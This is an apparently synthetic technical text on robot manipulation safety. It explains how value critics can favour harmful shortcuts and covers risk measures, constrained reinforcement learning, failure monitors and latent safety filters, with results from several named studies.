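A critic can estimate values accurately in a familiar kitchen and still give the highest value to an action that breaks something. Inferring that the action with the highest predicted value is safe requires four assumptions: the reward accounts for every harm that matters, the average does not mask a rare, severe outcome, the estimate is accurate for this situation, and it is accurate for this action. The last two can fail because estimates can be wrong in unfamiliar scenes, as the last section showed, and because choosing the highest of several estimates favours actions that the critic overrates. This section focuses on the first two, which can fail even if every estimate is exact.

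### A folded shirt and a broken glass

Suppose a robot is folding a shirt next to a glass of water. Its reward, like RECAP's, penalises each step and failure at the task. The arm can go around the glass and finish in 2,000 steps, or sweep straight across the table, knock the glass over and finish in 1,950. Both attempts end with a correctly folded shirt, so annotators mark both as successes.

The returns are −2,000 and −1,950, so a perfect critic gives the sweep the higher value, and training on its advantages makes the policy more likely to break the next glass. When the reward leaves out a harm, causing it earns a higher return whenever avoiding it takes extra time.

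Annotators can add some harms to the success criterion, as Amin and colleagues did with damage to cardboard boxes. This works only for damage that the annotators expect and that is visible on camera. *VLA-Stem* (2026) describes π\*0.6 and similar methods as improving task completion without making safe execution a central objective.

In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often policies complete tasks unsafely. They ran 24 policies on two simulated benchmarks without changing the tasks, and checked each attempt for up to eight kinds of safety violation. These include contact forces above 200 newtons, moving an uninvolved object by more than 5 millimetres, and tilting a carried object by more than 15 degrees.

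| Policy | Benchmark | Success | Attempts without a violation | Successful but unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | LIBERO | 69% | 77% | 11% |
| Cosmos Policy | LIBERO | 95% | 77% | 22% |
| π0.5 | LIBERO | 97% | 78% | 21% |
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | RoboCasa-365 | 43% | 52% | 20% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | RoboCasa-365 | 82% | 50% | 38% |

π0.5 succeeded far more often than OpenVLA but avoided violations about equally often. On the kitchen tasks of RoboCasa-365, between 38 and 56% of each policy's successful attempts contained a violation. Success still says something about safety, because 58% of all failed attempts contained a violation, compared with 22% of successful ones. A low predicted chance of success is therefore a weak warning of harm, and a high one is poor evidence of safety.

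These figures depend on how the team defined a violation. On one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful attempt by every policy broke a rule, so the rule may be too strict for that task. Simulators also reproduce brief impacts poorly. In a small trial on a real arm, 4 of 26 successful attempts were unsafe. Most of the policies learned by imitation, so the results don't show that training on values makes harm more common. The two LIBERO policies trained further with reinforcement learning avoided violations in 76% and 78% of attempts, about as often as the others.

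### How many steps a failure costs

Even when the reward counts a harm, the penalty may be too small to make the robot careful, as with the two ways of grasping the mug in the first section. Suppose a careful route takes 100 steps and fails 1% of the time, while a quick one takes 60 steps and fails 5% of the time. Each step costs 1, each failure costs a further C, and failed attempts last as long as successful ones:

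$$V_{\text{careful}} = -100 - 0.01\,C, \qquad V_{\text{quick}} = -60 - 0.05\,C$$

The careful route has the higher value only if 0.04C exceeds 40, so the penalty for a failure must be more than 1,000 steps. For an arm that takes 50 steps a second, that is 20 seconds of work. This penalty may be reasonable for putting a mug on the wrong shelf, but it is too small for burning someone's hand.

Measuring throughput favours the quick route even more. If the arm starts each attempt immediately after the last, it completes 2,850 tasks an hour on the quick route and 1,782 on the careful one. The quick route produces 60% more successes per hour, but it also raises failures from 18 to 150 per hour.

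A single penalty for all failures also hides the worst ones. Suppose 99 failures in 100 are each as bad as 200 extra steps, and the remaining one breaks something and is as bad as 100,000. The average failure is then as bad as about 1,200 extra steps, so the careful route is better. An engineer who sets C to 200 steps, to match a typical failure, will train the robot to take the quick route.

A value scale with a lower limit can have the same effect. If the scale ends at the length of the longest attempt, as RECAP's does, and that attempt took 600 steps, no outcome can have a value below −600. The careful route then averages −105 and the quick one −87, so the quick route scores higher however much damage a failure causes.

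### Two actions with the same average

Suppose now that the reward penalises every harm by the right amount. A robot has to carry a mug of hot coffee past a person's hand. Going around the hand always takes 100 steps. Going over it takes 50, but once in 1,000 attempts the coffee spills on the hand, which adds a penalty equal to 50,000 steps.

| | Around the hand | Over the hand |
|---|---|---|
| Usual return | −100 | −50 |
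| Return after a spill | – | −50,050 |
| Average return | −100 | −100 |
| Average of the worst 10% | −100 | −550 |
| Average of the worst 1% | −100 | −5,050 |

An ordinary critic gives both actions a value of −100, so a tiny estimation error decides which one the robot takes. The last two rows show a measure called *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes:

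$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(G) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} F^{-1}(u)\,du$$

Here $F^{-1}(u)$ is the return that a fraction u of outcomes do not exceed. For the route over the hand at α = 1%, spills make up a tenth of the worst 1% of outcomes and ordinary trips the rest, so the CVaR is 0.1 × (−50,050) + 0.9 × (−50) = −5,050. A smaller α puts more weight on disasters.

To compute this, the critic has to predict a distribution of returns instead of one number, as RECAP's does with its 201 bins. A program could start at the lowest bin, add up probabilities until they reach 1%, and average the returns within that 1%. Quantile QT-Opt, the 2019 extension of Google's grasping system, learns such a distribution and lets engineers choose how cautiously the robot grasps. Disagreement within an ensemble instead measures how uncertain the critics' estimates are, so five critics that have all learned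 the correct spill rate would show no disagreement about a dangerous action.

A tail measure can't account for an outcome that never appears in the data. If the spill rate is 1 in 1,000, there is a 55% chance that 600 attempts include no spill. In that case, the critic learns a return of −50 for the route over the hand, and that route scores better on both the average and the CVaR. After 600 attempts without a spill, the 95% upper confidence bound on the spill rate is still about 1 in 200.

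Developers can deliberately add examples of rare harms to the training data, for instance by causing them in a simulator. They then have to correct the estimates for the harms' true frequency, for the same reason as with DIVER's equal mix of successes and failures. Some harms are also hard to cause deliberately. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026), which trains a critic on unsafe events in simulation, lists very rare events as a limitation of its method.

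### Training with a separate limit on harm

Instead of choosing a price for each harm, engineers can set a limit on how much harm the policy may cause. They record harm as a *cost* c, separate from the reward r, and train the policy to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big]\le d$$

where d is the limit. In practice, the program trains on r − λc and adjusts the multiplier λ as it goes. If the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and harm becomes more expensive. If the cost is below the limit, λ falls.

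In the example with the two routes, suppose the average failure rate is limited to 2%. The best policy then takes the careful route three times in four and the quick one otherwise, because 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%. The penalty per failure, λ, is then 1,000 steps, which makes the two routes equally good. The engineer doesn't have to know this penalty, only the acceptable failure rate. But the limit applies to the average, so the policy still takes the quick, riskier route a quarter of the time.

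In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to VLAs and deliberately provoked unsafe behaviour during training. They report that, on a simulated mobile robot with an arm, the cumulative cost of violations was 84% lower than with the previous best method, and task success was slightly higher.

Tayal and Nambi later tested SafeVLA in their own simulations as a rival to their method. Compared with ordinary training, SafeVLA lowered the violation score by 86% when the robot only had to drive somewhere, but by 36% when it also had to fetch an object. On a fixed Franka arm reaching past an obstacle, the score fell by 70%, and the share of attempts that reached the goal without any violation rose from 10% to 34%. When they changed the colours in the scene, SafeVLA's violation score on the fetching task rose from 9.0 to 15.1, so its learned caution depended partly on how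 the training scenes looked.

*SafeDojo* (2026) compares several methods on manipulation tasks with obstacles. Its own method trains the policy inside a world model, so collisions can be simulated instead of real. One network estimates task success from the predicted images, and another estimates the probability of contact at each step. An attempt's collision score is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, which prevents a long attempt from diluting a short collision. The method trains without a critic, by sampling 16 attempts from the same starting point and favouring those that do better than the group's average.

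The table shows results in simulation, with obstacles close to the target object. All the methods started from the same version of OpenVLA-OFT.

| Method | Task success | Success without a collision | Share of successes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of collision-free demonstrations | 52% | 39% | 25% |
| PPO, reward only | 54% | 40% | 26% |
| World-model training, reward only (WMPO) | 61% | 45% | 26% |
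| SafeVLA | 54% | 45% | 17% |
| SafeDojo | 65% | 53% | 17% |
| Run-time filter (AEGIS) | 32% | 29% | 12% |

Training on the reward alone raised task success but left the share of successes with a collision unchanged, at about a quarter. The two methods with a limit on cost reduced that share to about a sixth. SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA comes from completing more tasks, because the two collided about equally often when they succeeded. When obstacles were further away, on the arm's path, their collision-free success rates were nearly identical, at 49.6% and 49.5%. On real Franka arms, SafeDojo succeeded without a collision in 70% of attempts over five tasks, but there were few trials.

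The filter in the last row comes from *VLSA* (2025), which criticises safety training for treating safety as a soft objective. The filter corrects actions at run time using explicit geometric constraints. With it, fewer of the robot's successes involved a collision, but the robot completed far fewer tasks.

*SafeDojo* limits a predicted cost, not real collisions. The average prediction for the selected policy was 0.10, half the permitted 0.20, yet at least 11% of attempts in the table succeeded after a collision. *SafeDojo* also counts a light brush against an obstacle the same as a hard hit. Training was also sensitive to the multiplier's starting value. On one task, starting values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 gave collision-free success rates of 38%, 58% and 26%.

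A low cost can also mean that the robot gave up. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a simulated robot looks for an apple. The original policy fails with a cost of 23. A method that checks only the next movement has the lowest cost, 3, but it ends the attempt early without reaching the apple. The paper's own method reaches the apple with a cost of 11.

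Fan and colleagues tried a simpler remedy for a policy that already succeeds almost every time. They formed 607 pairs of successful attempts from 1,600 attempts by π0.5. Each pair had one safe and one unsafe attempt with the same starting position. They trained the policy to prefer the safe one. Over three training runs, the share of attempts without a violation rose from 85% to an average of 91%, while success fell by less than one percentage point. The policy could not have learned this difference from success labels, because both attempts in every pair had succeeded.

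### Raising an alarm while the robot works

A run-time monitor is meant to detect a failure early enough for the robot to stop or ask for help. If a critic is already running, the simplest signal is a falling value. When V drops from 0.8 to 0.3 within half a second of a grasp, the mug has probably slipped. Disagreement among several critics is a better signal for unfamiliar situations, unless they all share the same error. Neither signal detects the broken glass in the shirt example, because the robot is still as likely to finish folding.

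A monitor can also use the policy's internal features, the intermediate numbers its network computes to produce an action. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to turn the features from a VLA's last layer into a failure score. Training requires recordings of successful and failed attempts, but nobody has to mark when a failure began. The score takes less than a millisecond to compute.

On simulated tasks that the detector was not trained on, a failed attempt had a higher peak score than a successful one in 78% of pairs, compared with 74% for the best earlier method. This measure uses the peak over the whole attempt, so it doesn't show how early the warning came. In one real-robot example, the alarm came after the policy had frozen, and in another it came after the object had slipped out of the gripper.

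*SAFE* sets its alarm threshold using *conformal prediction*. It records how the score changes over many successful attempts, then sets an upper limit for each moment so that at most a chosen share of new successful attempts, say 5%, will ever cross it. This guarantee requires new successful attempts to resemble the recorded ones, so it may fail on a new task. It also doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses. If the robot broke a glass in some of the recorded successes, the threshold is set as if breaking a glass were normal.

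Even a low rate of false alarms can be a nuisance when failures are rare. Suppose a policy fails in 100 of 1,000 attempts, and a detector catches 70 of those failures but raises an alarm in 5% of the 900 successes. Then 45 of its 115 alarms are false.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what an alarm saves. *RESCUE* (2026) calculates a break-even rate of false alarms for robots that stop and start again. In a simplified version of that calculation, suppose each correct alarm in the example saves 100 seconds of a hopeless attempt, or 7 seconds when averaged over all attempts. If each false alarm wastes 60 seconds of good work and 20 seconds of resetting, the detector saves time only if its false-alarm rate is below about 10%. A laboratory that also wants to prevent damage would accept a higher rate.

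Newer results on real robots are promising but rest on few attempts. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) tested a detector on the features of π0.5. On a stove task, it caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successes. The median alarm came two seconds before the operator stopped the robot. On a task with cups, it caught 8 of 14 failures, including all six on the second cup. It missed all four failures on the first cup because those attempts ended before the robot reached any state the detector had learned to recognise.

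Combining detectors can catch more kinds of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses one detector for erratic movements and another for robots that move smoothly without making progress. The robot stops if either raises an alarm, so if each detector has a false-alarm rate of 5%, the combined rate can be as high as 10%.

An alarm must also trigger a useful response. *AEGIS* (2026), a different system from the filter of the same name, criticises methods that simply let the failing policy try again. It hands control to a stronger policy instead.

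Two seconds is enough time to stop a slow failure, but there may be less time than that before a collision. Fan and colleagues found that forces above the limit typically lasted one control step on LIBERO and four on the kitchen tasks, with little build-up. Objects that the robot had pushed aside or tilted stayed that way much longer. A monitor could therefore notice a carried cup beginning to tilt, but a hard impact would often be over before anyone could react.

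### Force limits, speed limits and stops

The studies in this section measured unsafe behaviour in simulators and laboratories, and none of them traces an accident in a home or workplace to a value estimate. This is little evidence of how often such accidents happen, because the studies did not collect accident statistics. To trace an accident to a value estimate, investigators would need a record of the candidate actions and their scores, because a broken glass alone doesn't show whether the reward left out the harm or the critic misjudged the movement.

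Some protections work without a learned estimate. A safety controller can cap the arm's speed and stop the arm when the measured force passes a limit or someone presses the emergency stop. The speed limit is effective because the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed. An arm with an effective mass of 5 kilograms has 2.5 joules of kinetic energy at one metre per second and 0.16 joules at a quarter of that speed. These limits hold even if the critic gives a dangerous movement the highest possible value. They do little to protect the glass of water, which a slow, gentle push can knock over.

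The international standard ISO 10218:2025 sets the safety requirements for industrial robots. Part 1 (ISO, 2025) covers the design of the robot itself, which is classed as an incomplete machine because the application can add hazards. Part 2 covers the finished installation, including its operation and maintenance. The new edition also includes the rules for robots that work beside people, previously published separately as ISO/TS 15066 (RoboticsTomorrow, *Updated ISO 10218*, 2025).

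The standard requires an assessment of possible contacts between moving parts and operators, according to IDEC, a maker of safety switches. It also sorts robots into two classes by mass, maximum force and speed. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, explains that pressure limits matter most for sharp edges, such as those of a tool, and force limits for broad contact with the arm. The robot manufacturer Mitsubishi Electric notes that an emergency stop is mandatory. The standard now also requires a normal stop that brings the robot to rest safely, for example without letting go of its load. This would matter for a run-time monitor too, because an alarm that opens the gripper would drop the mug.

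Part 1 does not apply to household products or to service robots in places open to the public. It would therefore not cover a laundry-folding robot sold for home use, even if the same arm had to meet Part 1's requirements in an industrial laundry.

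## Value functions that predict unavoidable failure

Damage can become unavoidable before it is visible. For example, a robot pulls a mug off a crowded shelf and the handle drags a glass along. Once the glass is sliding fast enough towards the edge, no movement of the arm can stop it from falling, although the camera still shows it on the shelf. The robot is still just as likely to get the mug, so a value function that predicts task success gives no warning.

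A *safety value* estimates how close the robot will come to a specified failure even if it does its best to avoid that failure from now on. A *safety filter* checks this value at run time. The policy controls the arm unless the value gets too low, in which case the filter replaces the policy's action with one chosen to avoid the failure. Both ideas come from *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, a method in control theory for finding the states from which a system can still avoid failure.

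### The worst moment instead of the sum

The calculation starts from a margin ℓ(s), which is positive in safe situations and negative once the failure has happened. For the glass, it could be the distance to the edge of the shelf in centimetres. The safety value is then

$$V(s)=\min\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a}V(s')\}$$

where s' is the situation after action a. The maximum stands for the robot's best effort, and the minimum keeps the worst moment along the way.

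Suppose the glass starts 5 centimetres from the edge, and the robot can pull the mug fast or slowly.

| Pull | Margin at the start | After one step | After two | After three | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5 | 2 | −1 | – | −1 |
| Slow | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

After the slow pull, the glass stays where it is, with a margin of 3. After one step of the fast pull, the arm can no longer stop the glass. The margin is then 2, but the value is min(2, −1) = −1, so failure is certain one step before it is visible. The value at the start is min(5, max(−1, 3)) = 3, because the slow pull is still available.

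A task value adds up rewards, so high rewards at some steps can make up for a low one at another. If the margins were rewards, a path with margins 9, 9 and −1 would have a return of 17, compared with 10 for the slow pull. Its safety value is −1, however large the first two margins are. Engineers therefore don't have to decide how many seconds of work a broken glass is worth, but they still have to specify that breaking it counts as a failure.

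Because the value is a maximum, it describes the best possible avoidance rather than the behaviour of a particular policy, so the same filter can supervise a VLA, an older policy or a person steering the arm. The filter does not help complete the task, and an arm that never moves may have an excellent safety value.

### Learning the safety value from images

Engineers know the equations of motion for a car on flat ground and can compute V on a grid of positions and headings, but nobody has usable equations for an open bag of sweets in a gripper. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaces the equations with a world model. Its method, Latent Safety Filters, has four parts.

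The world model condenses the camera images into a *latent*, a set of numbers z, and predicts how an action changes it. A small classifier then computes the margin. People label recorded images as safe or failed, and training pushes the classifier's output above a positive number for safe images and below the negative of that number for failed ones. These labels mark only failures that are already visible.

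Reinforcement learning then finds the safety value and a matching *safety policy* entirely within the world model's predictions, so the robot doesn't have to spill anything further. The training target includes a discount:

$$V(z)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z)+\gamma\min\{\ell(z),\ \max_a\mathbb{E}[V(z')]\}$$

The discount makes repeated updates settle on a single solution, but it has to be close to 1. At γ = 0.95, the glass after the fast pull has a value of 0.05 × 2 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.85, which correctly predicts failure. At γ = 0.5, the value is +0.5, which wrongly indicates that the glass is safe when failure is unavoidable.

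At run time, the world model predicts the latent that would follow the policy's proposed action. If that latent's value is above a threshold ε, the arm executes the proposed action; otherwise, it executes the safety policy's action. In theory ε can be 0, but Nakamura's team used 0.4 in simulation and 0.3 on a real arm to allow for errors and delays.

Because the training target is an average, it can hide a rare accident, as a task value can. If a pull leaves a margin of 3 nine times in ten and otherwise drops the glass, which scores −1, the average value is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 2.6, and the filter allows the pull. Nakamura and colleagues mention the worst of several predictions, or CVaR, as alternatives to the average. The world model on their real arm predicts only one future per action, so it can't represent the unlucky outcome separately.

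### Tests on a car, blocks and a bag of Skittles

Nakamura's team first tested the filter on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, because a grid computation gives the correct answer for this problem. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 if a monitor identifies every safe state and never calls an unsafe one safe. The filter scored 0.984 from images, and a version that knew the car's exact position scored 0.987. The image-based filter's safety policy kept the car out of the obstacle from 240 of 250 difficult but safe starting states, compared with 246 for the version that knew the position. The car had three possible steering commands, and these results don't show that a monitor for a robot arm would be as accurate.

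In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks as long as neither fell over. In one recorded failure of 28 steps, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected the fall only at the end.

The table compares how a policy trained with a penalty for toppling blocks performs on its own, with the new filter, and with SQRL. SQRL, which comes from research on training with a limit on harm, uses a critic to estimate the risk of a violation and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold.

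| Method | Success without toppling | Toppled a block | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward only | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| With SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| With SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| With the latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Each row comes from 50 attempts, so the fall from 18 topplings to 10 is suggestive but could be chance. A small change in SQRL's threshold had a clearer effect, making the robot give up on most attempts. The table includes only one threshold for the latent filter, so it is weak evidence that the new method is easier to tune.

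On a real Franka arm, the failure was spilling Skittles from an open bag. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings: 1,000 with random movements, 150 in which a person lifted the bag without spilling, and 150 with spills. When a person steering the arm tried to yank the bag up by its closed end, the filter blocked the movement. It slowed the movement when they swung the bag from side to side, and did not intervene when they held it by the open end.

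The team also deliberately trained an unsafe policy on 100 demonstrations of people lifting the bag by its closed end. The opening was sealed on the inside for these demonstrations, so nothing could fall out. With an open bag, this policy spilled in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, a 63.6% reduction that is unlikely to be due to chance. The policy alone often spilled about 85% of the bag's contents, whereas three of the four spills with the filter were a single Skittle. A well-trained policy dropped one Skittle in 15 attempts both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

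### New colours and stiffer bags

The filter had learned from red bags on a wooden table. Nakamura's team replayed a movement known to cause spills and let the filter correct it. Nothing spilled from green or purple Skittles bags, or from a red bag on a black cloth. With M&M's bags, which are stiffer and hold sweets of different weights, the filter failed to prevent spills. For one of them, it intervened before the sweets fell out, but too late to stop the spill.

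This is the difference between appearance and physics described in the section on generalisation. The pretrained vision network gives similar numbers for bags that look alike, so a new colour hardly matters, but the part of the world model that predicts movement had learned only how a Skittles bag bends. These tests replayed one recorded movement, so they show that transfer to new colours is possible but not how reliable it is.

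The mathematics would give a guarantee if the model, the margin and the solution were all exact. Nakamura and colleagues say that even an optimally solved filter would offer assurance only with respect to its training data, meaning that the robot acts as well as it can to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". Their implementation has no formal assurance, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can each be wrong. It can prevent only failures that the world model can predict, and the world model needs some recordings of failures to predict them.

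### Specifying the failure with a picture

A latent safety filter of this kind has to be retrained for each new definition of failure. A robot that sweeps sweets off a table might have to keep them out of the left corner in one task but collect them there in another. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user specify the forbidden outcome at run time with an image, such as one of sweets in that corner.

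The filter must measure how similar the present situation is to the picture of the failure to avoid. The world model's raw latents were a poor basis for this, so the team trained a small network, called a projector, on labelled recordings. After projection, two images are similar if the objects lie in similar places. The margin is the negative of this similarity. During training, the program picks random images from the recordings and treats each as the failure to avoid, so the value function learns to take the picture as an input.

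In simulation, this flexible filter kept the car safe when it started from 92% of the starting states, about as many as a filter trained for one fixed obstacle (91%). Without the projector, this fell to 84%, and the filter classed almost half of the unsafe states as safe. On a real arm, Agrawal and colleagues replayed 30 sweeping movements with various forbidden regions. AnySafe protected these regions more often than a set of three fixed filters did, because a picture could also show a region between two of those the fixed filters covered.

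AnySafe uses conformal prediction, the calibration method described for alarms in the previous section, to decide how similar is too similar. On the real arm, the threshold is set so that the similarity measure recognises at least 90% of new cases that the user would call a failure, assuming those cases resemble the calibration images. The 90% figure applies to the similarity measure but not to the value function that reinforcement learning builds on it. AnySafe also works only for pictures like those in the world model's training data, so a photo of a broken glass would be useless if no glass ever appeared there.

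### Small corrections instead of a last-minute takeover

Switching to the safety policy at the last moment can make the arm jerk and disrupt the task. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, describes newer latent filters designed for smoother control.

One way to get smoother control is a *barrier function* h, which is also positive in safe situations but limits how fast the robot may use up its margin:

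$$h(z')\ \ge\ (1-\eta)\,h(z)$$

With η = 0.25, an action may reduce h from 4 to 3, but near the boundary only from 1 to 0.75. The program picks the permitted action closest to the policy's proposal. The arm therefore slows gradually as the glass nears the edge, while a switching filter would let it continue at full speed and then take over.

A barrier function defined on a world model's latent state protects the real robot only if it includes a safety margin proportional to the model's prediction error. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) summarises the proof of this by Lutkus and colleagues. Earlier work by Mootz adds a second margin for situations that differ in safety but have the same latent state. Computing either margin requires the true state of the world, which a robot with cameras doesn't have.

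### Predictions that make a dangerous action look safe

A world model can predict a safe outcome simply because it has no data about the dangerous one. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car driving towards a forbidden area that it never enters in the recordings. In the predicted images, the car reaches the edge of the area and then reappears somewhere safe. A safety value learned from such predictions would rate the drive as safe.

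Their method, UNISafe, treats a lack of data as a failure in its own right. Alongside the world model, the team trains five small networks (ten for the car) that each predict the next latent as a bell curve. It then compares the spread of all the curves combined with the average spread of the single curves:

$$u = H\Big(\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k} p_k\Big)-\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k}H(p_k)$$

Here $p_k$ is the prediction of network k, and H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The measure u distinguishes uncertainty caused by missing data from ordinary chance. If a wet mug sometimes slips, all five networks should give the same broad curve, so u is zero. If the data contain nothing like the movement, each network gives a different curve and the combined curve is broader than the individual ones, so u is large.

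The threshold for u, called ε, comes from held-out recordings. For the block task below, the team took 100 recordings, found the level of u that 95% of the steps in each one stay under, and set ε to the 96th smallest of these levels. If a new attempt comes from the same source as the recordings, the probability is at least 95% that no more than 5% of its steps exceed ε. This guarantee limits false alarms about familiar movements, but does not limit how many unfamiliar movements the measure misses.

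Finally, the margin becomes

$$\ell_{\text{new}}=\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\}$$

which is negative if a failure has happened or the uncertainty is above the threshold (κ is a scaling factor). Reachability does the rest. The safety value is now negative in any situation from which the robot can't avoid both known failures and uncertain territory.

In simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Each row below summarises 1,000 attempts.

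| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Value trained with CQL's penalty | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, chance not separated from missing data | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the original filter. Conservative Q-learning, which lowers the values of unfamiliar actions, did not achieve this reduction. The choice of measure matters because a filter that also avoids actions whose outcomes vary by ordinary chance (last row) prevents hardly any additional failures but leaves over a quarter of the attempts unfinished.

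The team then had a real arm play Jenga, with 720 recordings that included 90 collapses. In replays of 50 movements that had brought the tower down, UNISafe failed less often than the original filter. If even the safety policy's action has an uncertainty above the threshold, UNISafe halts the robot until a person steps in. A block in a new colour didn't trigger this halt, but larger visual changes did.

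Seo and colleagues state that only the uncertainty detector has a statistical guarantee. The filter as a whole also depends on a value function that reinforcement learning only approximates, and it assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe situation and that no unexpected disturbances occur.

### Comparing each prediction with the next image

Five networks trained on the same recordings can all make the same wrong prediction. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated car that drives onto a slippery patch, where it moves one and a half times as fast as in the training data. The disagreement between UNISafe's networks barely changes on the patch and stays below the threshold until the car crashes. Another method, ACoFi, raises its threshold when the critic's estimates conflict with the critic's training targets. This also fails, because the estimates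 and the targets came from the same wrong model and so are consistent with each other.

Cao and Bansal use a more direct signal. At every step, the robot can compare the latent that the world model predicted with the latent computed from the new camera image:

$$e_t=\lVert z_t-\hat z_t\rVert$$

The prediction error jumps as soon as the robot reaches the slippery patch. The filter uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, finds the latent state with the lowest safety value within that radius, and bases its decision on that value. When predictions are accurate, the radius is small and the filter rarely interferes, but large errors widen the radius and make the robot more cautious.

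A rule called *adaptive conformal inference* sets the radius to the $(1-\alpha_t)$ quantile of past errors. The number $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.2, so at first about 80% of errors should fall within the radius. Each error outside the radius lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which makes the next radius larger, and each error inside raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.01. A fixed cap on the radius, calculated from held-out recordings, keeps the search close to the prediction, although some latents within it may still match no real scene. The robot begins each attempt with the radius at this cap because it has no past errors to use yet.

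The task for a real Franka arm was to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. In each of three conditions, the team replayed 20 failed and 20 successful movements with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs.

| Condition | Outcome for the failed movements |
|---|---|
| Like the training data | All four filters rescued a significant number |
| Sudden, forceful throw | UNISafe and the new filter still rescued many; the original filter and ACoFi hardly any |
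| Camera images ten frames old | The best rival rescued half as many as the new filter |

The last condition corresponds to a delay of two thirds of a second. The old images looked normal, so the networks in UNISafe agreed with each other even though the predictions no longer matched what was happening. In a simulated task where an arm had to carry a globe past a vase, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate with a deliberately inaccurate world model, but it often stalled. Cao and Bansal were comparing their own method with other methods, but the results from UNISafe's developers also show it stopping too often.

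Their theorem bounds the share of steps on which the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings used on the real arm and an attempt of 170 steps, or about 11 seconds, this share is at most 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.1 = 55%, with probability at least 75%. The theorem therefore allows the radius to be too small on more than half the steps, and it doesn't bound the number of dropped tomatoes. The good results on the arm are experimental and go well beyond what the theorem guarantees.

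The terms of the bound also rest on different assumptions. The adaptive rule works for any sequence of errors, because it corrects itself after each miss. The cap requires new attempts to resemble the calibration recordings, and an active filter can break this assumption by making recovery movements that those recordings don't contain. The robot also becomes more careful only after a prediction has been wrong, which may be enough for a slippery floor but is too late if the first wrong prediction comes when the glass goes over the edge.

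### Information that the latent leaves out

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) distinguishes two ways a filter can lack the information it needs. In an *estimation gap*, the observations don't show whether the failure is happening now. For example, a colour camera doesn't show that a pan is overheating. In a *prediction gap*, the robot could see the failure once it happened but can't predict it from the current images. For example, a spill is easy to see, but images of an opaque bottle don't show whether it is full and would spill if tilted.

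The network can also lose visible information when it compresses the image. Mootz and colleagues measure how this loss affects a safety filter. They group recorded actions into *cells* of similar latents and similar movements. If a cell contains nine safe actions and one dangerous one, a filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse all ten to prevent the accident. The *overlap* is the share of all safe actions that lie in such mixed cells, so this kind of filter must refuse at least that share to block every recorded dangerous action.

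The test is a simulated maze in which a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. A block stands in a different place each time and is visible only in the camera image. When the filter refuses an action, it brakes the ball. The filter can use the planner's latent, a latent trained for planning and safety together, or the latent of a separate network trained only to tell safe actions from dangerous ones.

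| Latent that the filter reads | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Dangerous actions accepted | Same, if the block is the danger | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's | 96–97% | 30% | 1.8% | 15% | 39% |
| Trained for both | 94–96% | 32% | 2.1% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate | 44–46% | 16% | 2.1% | 3% | 72% |

The planner's latent contains almost no information about the block. This was tested on 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, so that the same push is safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The filter on the planner's latent did not distinguish the two scenes in any pair, while the filter with a separate network distinguished them in 86% of pairs. With the separate-network filter, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, and far fewer attempts ended in a collision.

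The team calibrated all three filters to accept at most 2% of dangerous actions. This bound holds for any latent, even a poor one, provided that new dangerous actions resemble the ones used for calibration. However, a filter can meet the bound overall and still accept more than 2% of one kind of dangerous action. In the table, the filter on the planner's latent accepts 15% of the pushes into the block, but it meets the bound within the margin of error because most dangers in the maze are walls. The bound also applies to one action at a time. If a policy proposes ten dangerous actions and the errors are independent, a filter that accepts 2% of such actions has an 18% chance of accepting at least one.

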